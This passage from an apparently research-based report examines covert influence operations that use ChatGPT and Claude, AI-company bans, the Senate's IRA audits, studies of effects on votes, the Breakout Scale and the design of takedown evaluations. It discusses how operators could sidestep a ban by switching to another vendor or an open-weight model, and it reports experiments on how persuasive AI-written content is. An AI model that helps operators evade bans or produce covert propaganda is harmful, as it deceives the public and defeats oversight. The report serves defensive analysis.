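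The possible link to the IRA is an organization known as Politology or La Compania. Investigations with Impact's *Breached* (2026) describes Politology as the historical influence branch of Prigozhin's Wagner Group. According to an investigation that Lautman summarizes, leaked documents indicate that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took over Politology after Prigozhin's death.

OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to Politology, but it noted two connections. The operators claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to Politology, including anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. The claims are weak evidence, because these operators are known to have claimed credit for other people's work.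 The questions could have come from employees following news about their own organization, but a competitor might have asked the same things.

### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists who offered articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to online publications. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long English articles, draft pitches to editors and write internal reports. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. That is about one article a month for each invented journalist, which a freelancer could manage without AI.

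ChatGPT probably helped mainly by making the articles read well. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that it helped the operators write language that "looked and felt and read authentic", and that legitimate outlets published the result. NPR identified one outlet as the community section of the American website Daily Kos, where, according to Bot Mutiny, staff do not review users' posts before they appear. Another was Middle East Monitor, a British publication, which did not respond to NPR.

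The same operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. Because one group used one model for both, the difference in ratings probably has more to do with where the material appeared than with how well the operators wrote. The articles' readership is unknown. Antoniuk reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that does not show how many of them read an article by an invented journalist.

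OpenAI could not identify the operators. It thought their activity looked like the work of a commercial contractor. If so, they might never have named their client in a prompt.

### The Chinese clusters

In two earlier cases, operators relied on comments from fake accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China.

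The first was "Data Center Bandwagon", whose operators posed as Americans worried about their electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available when demand is high. They took the details from a legitimate regional newspaper, and X accounts that were probably fake posted the strips beside links to real news stories.

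The same group tried to harass Chinese critics abroad. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li". Refusals can block requests like that, but there is no good reason to refuse a request for a comment about electricity prices. The operators also posed as Chinese immigrants to the United States and had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer who they hoped would criticize American policy. OpenAI thought this was a new tactic. If it had worked, the operators would have reached an audience without having to build one.

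The operators of the second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. They specified that the cartoons should show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with coordinated comments. Their prompts contained language typical of people connected with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not say which institution they worked for.

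This case shows how investigators can look for connected accounts beyond those posting their own model's text. The X accounts that posted ChatGPT's output often interacted with a second group, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None of the second group's posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, but accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. All the accounts quoting it seemed fake. They dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them all independently, which gives some support to OpenAI's judgment. Another account had shared the same images as an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI said this was not enough to connect the two.

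Neither cluster found much of an audience. The table compares them with the October cases.

| Activity | Main use of ChatGPT | Route to readers | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Internal reports | News stories and a front research center | Five |
| Bogus Bylines articles | Editing articles and pitches | Online publications | Four |
| Bogus Bylines comments | Writing comments | Social media | Two |
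| Data Center Bandwagon | Comments and images | Fake social media accounts | none given |
| Tech and Tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Fake X accounts | One |

OpenAI sees a similar pattern across its 30 cases, in which operations that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts. Ben Nimmo, who co-wrote the Peace Data study before joining the company, told NPR (2025) that AI helps operators produce and translate more material but does not solve their main problem, which is distribution. (The Breakout Scale gives higher ratings to material that the media pick up, so the pattern is partly a result of how it measures reach.)

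### What a ban achieves

How much a ban hurts an operator depends on what the operator would use instead of the model. If a generated comment costs a tenth of a cent and a human-written one costs 60 cents, a ban that forced the operator to hire writers would make each comment 600 times as expensive. If the operator could open a new account or use another company's model, the cost would hardly change.

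Bans also do less harm to operations that use AI for minor tasks. Without ChatGPT, the people behind Dark Clark would have to write their own reports, but they would still have their front organization and their contacts. OpenAI may have hurt them more by publishing its findings, since the center's researchers could then learn who had hired them. Exposure also has limits. Fortune (2026) reported that after OpenAI described the Burke Institute as the core of a Russian operation, the institute rejected the findings and its website stayed online.

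Operators can return after a ban. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes new accounts from a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that OpenAI had already reported on in October 2024. The operators were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos, so they did not depend on OpenAI. They may have chosen those tools because they wanted to make video, not because OpenAI's actions had driven them elsewhere.

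An organization that subscribes to AI models from two companies can keep working if one bans it, unless the companies share enough information to act together. Invoices show that Politology subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude for its work in the Central African Republic, according to research that Lautman cites. The researchers did not establish whether those subscriptions were connected to Dark Clark.

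An operator using an open-weight model could not be banned from it, because nobody can withdraw a file that the operator has already downloaded. The planted campaigns in TeleTwin showed that such models are good enough for much of this work. An operator would need some technical skill and a suitable computer, but both are easy to hire.

Chinese operators have at least planned to use open-weight models that run on local computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes a person connected with Chinese law enforcement who tried to use ChatGPT to plan "cyber special operations" against Japan's prime minister. According to OpenAI, China's strategy for such operations emphasizes Chinese models of this kind. Yet the operators in both June clusters used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not say why. They may have wanted better English, or they may have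 thought a ban would do them too little harm to be worth avoiding.

Neither the June clusters nor "Stop News" is a documented case of an operator moving to an open-weight model because of a ban. But an AI company would have trouble detecting such a move, because it cannot tell from its own records whether a banned operator has given up or gone elsewhere. It could learn more by watching the social media accounts it had matched to the banned user. If those accounts kept posting at the same rate and in equally good English, the operator had probably found a replacement.

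A ban also cuts off the company's view of the operation, so the company faces much the same choice as a platform that has found part of a network. If it waits, it may find more accounts or learn who the client is, but the operator keeps using the model in the meantime. Waiting makes more sense with an operation like Dark Clark, whose operators used ChatGPT mainly to describe their own work, than with one that uses the model to write thousands of comments, or messages to a particular victim.

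### Which cases become public

AI companies decide which operations to describe, and outsiders cannot check most of the prompts behind their conclusions. OpenAI also had a stake in the June cases, because it needs new data centers and one of the clusters had links to accounts spreading false claims about its product. OpenAI acknowledged that the Chinese operators were exploiting real public concerns and had found almost no audience, which led PC Gamer to ask whether the operations mattered at all. The cases are useful evidence of what Chinese operators were trying to do, but not of why Americans oppose data centers.

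OpenAI's published cases also leave out anyone who never used its models and users who gave its investigators no reason to look. Careful operators are probably overrepresented in both groups. Someone who writes prompts in English, keeps internal reports elsewhere and uses the model only to polish articles would look much like an ordinary journalist. The operators whom companies catch may therefore be less skilled than those they miss, and the 30 cases cannot show how common covert AI use is or how well it usually works.

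## Judging whether a takedown worked

When a platform takes down a network, it can immediately announce how many accounts it removed. That number measures how much its investigators found, not whether the takedown did any good. The operators may have replaced the accounts within a week, or nobody may have been reading them. Judging a takedown fairly requires answering four questions, each of which needs its own evidence.

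| Question | Evidence it needs | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the platform remove the right accounts? | The grounds for each removal, and a second opinion on a sample | The platform |
| Did the operation's activity fall? | Daily posts before and after, including replacements and other platforms | Platforms, and outsiders for public posts |
| Did fewer people see it? | Views by genuine users before and after | The platform |
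| Did beliefs or votes change? | Surveys of people who saw the posts and similar people who did not | Researchers, if they can learn who saw what |

Public evidence shows reasonably well which of the IRA's accounts the platforms removed and how far its activity on Twitter fell. Outsiders know much less about how many people stopped seeing its posts. The studies of beliefs and votes examine the effects of the IRA's posts, not the effects of removing them.

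SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous way to assess online influence is to compare people's behavior with what they would probably have done without it, which makes views and likes only intermediate evidence. That standard is right for claims about beliefs and votes but too demanding as a test of every takedown. Few operations are large enough for a survey to detect their effects, and a platform can reasonably want fake accounts gone even if they persuade nobody.

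### What the Senate's auditors could check

The Senate Intelligence Committee had little ability to find IRA accounts itself, so it relied on Facebook, Twitter and Google. From late 2017, they gave it material from accounts that their investigators had linked to the IRA. The Committee passed this material to two outside teams. Renée DiResta of New Knowledge, a cybersecurity company, led one. Philip Howard of Oxford University and John Kelly of Graphika led the other, which had seven months and worked under a nondisclosure agreement.

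| Company | What it supplied | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, including Instagram | Posts from 81 pages and 133 Instagram accounts, and about 3,400 ads | Personal profiles, groups, and posts in languages other than English |
| Twitter | Tweets and account details for 3,841 accounts | How it had identified the accounts |
| Google | YouTube videos, images of ads, and tables in PDFs that software could not read | Almost all context and metadata |

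The teams could count posts, date them, sort them by theme and compare platforms, but they had much less evidence of the posts' effect. Facebook's data showed that users left almost 3.5 million comments on IRA posts, but DiResta and colleagues report that the platforms did not include the comments themselves, even anonymized. Those comments would have been the best available record of whether Americans agreed with the posts, argued with them or recognized them as fake. The companies also left out data on how people came to follow the accounts. Google's files were so sparse that Howard and colleagues measured activity on YouTube by counting links to YouTube videos in IRA tweets.

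The data did not identify unique users either, which led to a mistake in one of the audits. Howard and colleagues' summary states that over 30 million users shared IRA posts on Facebook and Instagram, but their data section gives just under 31 million *shares* on Facebook and explains that the data cannot show how many people shared them. Someone who shared 50 posts counts 50 times, so the number of people was probably much smaller.

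Neither team could check whether the companies had identified the right accounts. DiResta and colleagues assumed they had. The Committee did not independently determine this either, although it noted that later outside research supported much of the companies' work. In 2019 Twitter withdrew 228 accounts, about 6 percent of those it had given the Senate. These were probably not the IRA's, though Twitter may still have been right to remove them from its platform.

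DiResta and colleagues found accounts that the companies had missed. They followed one of the removed Twitter accounts to "Friends of Russia", a Facebook page in Arabic and English that had about 9,600 likes and had last posted in May 2018. They also found active Twitter bots that resembled ones the IRA had apparently acquired.

When two teams investigate a network independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many accounts both missed. Suppose one team finds 300 accounts, the other finds 200, and 120 are on both lists. The first team found 60 percent of the second team's accounts (120/200). If it found the same share of the whole network, the network has about 500 accounts (300/0.6). Together the teams found 380, so both missed about 120. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the most conspicuous accounts. The Senate's two teams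 could not have used this method to test the companies' lists, because both started from those lists.

### Public archives and what access remains

On October 17, 2018, Twitter published the IRA accounts it had identified so far, together with 770 others that may have originated in Iran. The release contained more than 10 million tweets and over two million images, videos and broadcasts. Much of what outsiders know about the IRA's methods comes from this release, including when IRA personas replied to strangers, how long accounts sat idle and which posting apps they used. Facebook published data about the accounts it removed, but only Twitter's archive included the raw posts.

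Even this archive was a poor source for judging whether removal worked. Twitter did not disclose when it had blocked each account, so researchers could not compare activity before and after (Almond, Du and Vogel, 2022, *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*). The archive also includes only the IRA's side of its conversations with other users, and does not list who saw each tweet.

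Outsiders have less access to platform data now than they did then. Twitter has ended free access for researchers, and Meta has closed CrowdTangle. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asked who could independently establish whether platforms' new safety measures for teenagers were working, and the same question applies to takedowns.

The main legal route to platform data is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on services used each month by at least 10 percent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), regulators added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026. Article 40 of the act requires them to give approved researchers data for studying "systemic risks", which include risks to elections. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital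 Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, calls this access helpful but "not a perfect solution".

The act never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering ready-made sets of anonymous totals. Judging a takedown requires individual posts and the dates of removal, so a monthly total of removed accounts would not help. Researchers would also have to show that an operation posed a risk in the EU, which could be difficult for one aimed at Americans. It is unclear whether ChatGPT's listing as a search engine would let researchers see what banned influence operators asked it to write.

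The act also requires these services to assess their own risks every year and pay for an outside audit. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the resulting reports as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and built a searchable library of them. The audits cover a company's safeguards in general, from illegal content to child safety, so they can't replace evidence about a particular network.

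### Whether the IRA changed attitudes or votes

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked the posts that individual Americans could have seen to those people's opinions, using data that the Senate's auditors lacked. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked them afterward whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected the roughly 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and searched them for tweets from accounts that Twitter had attributed to the IRA.

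Most of the IRA posts that respondents could have seen appeared in a few people's feeds. One percent of the respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four IRA posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organizations. The median respondent's feed contained none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so most of the IRA's audience on Twitter already favored its candidate.

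Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers in April and October on eight issues, such as a border wall and tariffs on China. They found no meaningful link between exposure to IRA posts and changes in people's opinions or in how far apart they thought the candidates were. Because a small study can miss a real effect, they also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, the limit was 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary). If changes in answers had a standard deviation of 30 points on the survey's 100-point scale, that would be six points. The study therefore rules out large effects on opinion, but modest effects remain possible.

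On votes, the best estimate was that exposure reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The top of that range is almost equal to Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. The study calls Wisconsin his narrowest win, but Michigan was closer. Wisconsin is still the right comparison, because Clinton needed all three of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin to win the election, and Trump's margin was largest in Wisconsin.

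The two figures look closer than they are, because the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who made up about 21 percent of American adults. A gain of 0.78 points among them would be about 0.16 points among all voters (0.21 × 0.78). If every one of those votes came directly from Clinton, the margin would move by 0.33 points, less than half of what Trump won Wisconsin by. (This assumes that Twitter users voted at the same rate as other people and that Wisconsin was typical.)

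The study has important limits. The researchers knew which posts appeared in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. Nobody assigned the posts at random, so people whose feeds contained many of them may have differed from others in ways that hid an effect. About 15 people accounted for so much of the exposure that the study can't show how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

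Bail and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from weaker data in an earlier study, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's Impact* (2020). They followed 1,239 Republican and Democratic users and found that interacting with IRA accounts had no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behavior. People who interacted with the accounts tended to hold strong views already. But as Eady and colleagues note, the data covered one month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts. The result can't be used to estimate what the IRA achieved in 2016.

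### Links and Russian holidays

In two papers, Zannettou and colleagues instead measured whether the IRA's accounts caused other people to post the same links. They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. If a link appears on Reddit soon after IRA accounts tweet it, and more often than Reddit's usual activity would explain, the model attributes some of those Reddit posts to the IRA's influence.

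*Disinformation Warfare* (2018) found that the accounts had very little influence on which news links went viral, but *Who Let The Trolls Out* (2018) found that Russian accounts were "extremely influential and efficient" at spreading links on Twitter. The second paper deserves more weight because it had better data, which is probably why the results differ. It used about 10 million posts by Russian and Iranian accounts, compared with 27,000 tweets from about 1,000 accounts in the first. But neither paper measures persuasion, since people can share a link without changing their minds. The model can also wrongly attribute posts to the accounts' influence when an outside event prompted them, such as breaking news that everyone posts within the hour.

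Almond and colleagues used Russian public holidays as a natural experiment, because the holidays changed how much the IRA posted for reasons unrelated to American politics. IRA accounts posted about 35 percent less on those days, presumably because staff had the day off. On PredictIt, a betting market open only to Americans, the Republicans' implied chance of winning the 2016 election was about 0.9 percentage points lower on Russian holidays, and the Democrats' was about one point higher. A smaller market run from Iowa showed a similar pattern.

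This is the strongest published evidence that the IRA affected the election campaign, but it is not very strong. It rests on 15 holidays and on bettors' estimates of a candidate's chances, not on votes. It is also hard to see why traders would respond within a day to a drop in tweets that most Americans never saw. The same method found no effect on the mood of English-language tweets, on stock prices or on early odds for the 2020 election. Almond and colleagues declined to calculate the effect of the tweets alone, because IRA staff presumably also posted less on Facebook and Instagram on holidays.

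Their method is still useful for judging takedowns. A holiday reduces an operation's output for a day without changing anything else in American politics, so it resembles a small, temporary takedown timed independently of American news. By contrast, platforms tend to remove accounts just before elections or after news reports, when public debate is changing for other reasons too.

### How much removal could have gained

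A takedown cannot prevent more harm than the accounts would have done. If the IRA's tweets changed few votes in 2016, removing its Twitter accounts before the election could not have kept many votes from changing. The large engagement figures from the Senate audits don't show how many votes changed, because they count reactions, and many of the people who reacted may already have agreed with the posts.

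The argument applies to how exposure on Twitter affected votes, and the IRA did much of its work elsewhere. Facebook and Instagram account for most of the engagement in the audits, but nobody has published a study like Eady's for either platform. The Senate Intelligence Committee also found that the IRA targeted African Americans more than any other group, and it sometimes urged them to stay home on election day. Eady's survey of 1,496 people could easily miss an effect on turnout in one group. The study also doesn't cover the rallies that the IRA organized or the emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked.

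An influence operation can do harm without changing anyone's vote. Targets of harassment suffer even if no onlooker is persuaded, and people who befriend a fake activist have been deceived even if they agree with everything the activist posts. A takedown may also stop a network that has little influence today before it can improve and gain more.

Eady and colleagues also suggest that the IRA may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to distrust the election result. If so, an alarming announcement about a removed network could help the operators by spreading the same distrust. If few real people saw the accounts, the platform can reduce that risk by reporting it.

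### Research on removal itself

Very few researchers have tested whether takedowns work. *Review of social science research on the impact of countermeasures*, from Princeton's Empirical Studies of Conflict Project, covers 223 studies published since 1972. Three-quarters tested fact-checks and similar corrections. None tested the removal of accounts or examined measures aimed at the people producing the material. Only 2 percent of the studies measured what people did online.

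Corrections are much easier to study than takedowns. A researcher can show a correction to half of a survey's participants and compare their answers with the other half's, but cannot randomly choose which fake accounts a platform removes. Platforms also delete the accounts' posts, so a researcher who learns of a takedown from the announcement is too late to find out who saw them. The review suggests collecting posts continuously, so that the data already exist when a takedown happens. Researchers have studied terrorist videos this way.

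The review dates from 2021, but little had changed three years later. *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (Bateman and Jackson, 2024), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found "virtually no published research" on whether takedowns reduce disinformation or its impact. A companion summary, *Key Takeaways From Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024), rates ten measures, and the table shows five of them.

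| Measure | How much researchers know | How effective it seems | How easily it scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing networks of fake accounts | Limited | Modest | Modest |
| Sanctions, indictments, cyber operations and other statecraft | Modest | Limited | Modest |
| Fact-checking | Significant | Modest | Modest |
| Labeling posts | Modest | Modest | Easy |
| Changing recommendation algorithms | Limited | Significant | Modest |

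In the effectiveness column, "modest" means that a measure has a noteworthy effect but one limited in size or duration, or that it carries some risk of backfiring. Fact-checking and account removal have the same effectiveness rating, but the rating for fact-checking is based on a large body of research and the rating for removal on a few fragments of evidence.

Facebook claimed in 2021 that its takedowns had made influence operations less effective and pushed them toward smaller platforms, but it gave outsiders too little data to check this. A leaked draft of an outside review that Twitter commissioned the same year found that analysts could not measure the effect of their own enforcement "because information is not being preserved". Twitter employees apparently believed that operators adapted quickly and that removals added little to their costs.

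US intelligence agencies were somewhat more positive. They judged that the IRA tried some short-lived new tactics before the 2020 election, probably because companies and law enforcement had made its old personas harder to use. This is evidence that the removals inconvenienced the IRA, but it doesn't show whether they affected voters. The agencies may not study how foreign operations affect American politics.

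### The Breakout Scale

Most investigators can't run surveys, so they rate how far an operation's material spread. Ben Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale for this in 2020, while he was at Graphika. According to Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, the first three categories cover material that stays on social media. In Category Two, the material reaches several communities or several platforms, and in Category Three it reaches several of each. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media pick up its material, and Category Five when celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it. In Category Six, the material leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

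An investigator can apply the scale to a new operation on the day it is discovered, using only public evidence, so it is useful for deciding which operations need attention first. But it measures where material spread, not how many people it reached or how it affected them. The IRA would probably qualify for Category Six because its personas persuaded Americans to hold rallies, yet the best study of its tweets found no measurable change in votes.

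Fake engagement can also distort a rating. If an operator buys likes from accounts that appear to belong to several communities, a Category One operation can look like a Category Two. OpenAI had this problem with "Sneer Review", whose rating depended on whether its likes and views were real. Investigators can check whether the accounts that engaged belong to the operation itself, as researchers did with @TEN_GOP's retweets. That check misses engagement bought from a click farm, which sells to many unrelated customers. Coverage by a known newspaper is harder to fake, so the higher categories are less vulnerable.

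The scale is too coarse to measure the effect of most takedowns. If a removal cuts an operation's real audience from 100,000 people to 1,000, but those 1,000 still belong to several communities on two platforms, the rating stays at Three.

It is also better suited to operations that try to go viral than to those that don't. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations with AI and how far personas have become part of a community. The paper cites the commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 accounts, whose operator preferred steady contact to attention. A persona that spends six months befriending 30 local activists would be rated Category One, although it might matter more than a video with a million views.

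### What persuasion experiments can show

The evidence on votes comes from posts that people wrote in 2016. If AI-written material is more persuasive than those posts, removing it could prevent more harm than removing the IRA's accounts did. Experiments show that AI models can persuade people who pay attention to them.

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns on 8,221 Americans. Among people who had read nothing, 24 percent agreed with an article's main claim. Agreement was 47 percent among those who read the original article and 44 percent among those who read a version by GPT-3, a model from 2020. An operator using even this old model could save nearly all the labor and lose little persuasive power.

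Conversations with AI may persuade people more than articles do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. Talking with a model changed opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a short message by the same model, and over a third of the change remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

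These effects are much larger than any researchers have measured from the IRA, mainly because the participants had agreed to read or talk. Suppose an article raises agreement by 19 points among its readers, but only one in 100 people in the target population reads it. Average agreement in that population rises by 0.19 points. If 40 percent of the effect lasts a month, the increase shrinks to about 0.08 points. People outside an experiment also see arguments from the other side. Eady's respondents, for example, saw dozens of posts a day from news organizations and politicians.

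Bateman and Jackson argue that, with generative AI, belief often depends less on how realistic material is than on repetition, the apparent authority of the source and whether the material fits a person's group loyalties. A network of personas could exploit some of these factors, particularly repetition, but an experiment with a single article doesn't test the effect of repetition. Laboratory results may therefore understate one part of a campaign's effect, even though they greatly overstate how many people pay attention.

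The conversation experiments are relevant to replies on demand only if strangers answer those replies, and very few did in OpenAI's cases. The person most likely to read a hostile comment is the person who wrote the post, and the comment's main effect may be to make that person post less, which no persuasion experiment measures.

### A usable evaluation

A platform has to plan its evaluation before it removes any accounts, because removal destroys much of the evidence. It should save every post by the accounts, with its time and view count, and record the evidence against each account and the date of its removal. It should also save the full thread around each reply. A researcher who sees only the reply "Typical of this government" can't tell whether it is a complaint, a joke or part of a coordinated attack. The platform can replace genuine users' names with codes before sharing the data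 with approved researchers.

An independent reviewer should then examine a random sample of the accounts without knowing what the platform concluded about them. The sample should include some genuine accounts that post about similar subjects, so that the reviewer can't assume every account is fake. The review gives an error rate for the removal, which no platform publishes routinely.

To measure activity and views, researchers need a comparison group because public debate changes from week to week. The table gives an invented example for a network that attacked a politician in comments. It shows how many comments per post, on average, made the network's main accusation.

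| | Month before removal | Month after removal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts of the kind the network targeted | 40 | 26 | −14 |
| Similar posts that it left alone | 25 | 22 | −3 |

The accusation was becoming less common even on posts that the network had left alone. Subtracting that decline gives an estimated effect of 11 comments per post (14 − 3). If the network had written 12 of the original 40 comments, replacement accounts or real users may have written about one in their place. The method assumes that both kinds of post would have followed the same trend without the takedown. Researchers can test this by checking whether they did in earlier months. The 2026 study of X's location labels used the same approach.

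Removing a network's accounts in two random batches, a week apart, would give a stronger comparison. The platform would have to leave known fake accounts online for that week, which is hard to defend if they are harassing someone or an election is near. But platforms sometimes wait anyway to find more of a network, and random batches would add little harm in those cases. The researchers should keep counting for at least three months, including on other platforms, so that they don't judge a takedown successful when the network has moved or returned. They should count views separately from comments, and check whether the people the network attacked began to post more.

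Measuring beliefs is far more expensive. A common rule of thumb for a simple comparison of two equal groups is that each needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 400 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.05, the average size in Eady's study, requires about 6,400. Very few people in a random sample would have seen the network's posts, so researchers would also have to recruit people who had, and survey them before the removal. This is worth attempting before a major election if the network has a large genuine audience. For a few hundred commenting accounts with no followers, counting comments and views is enough.
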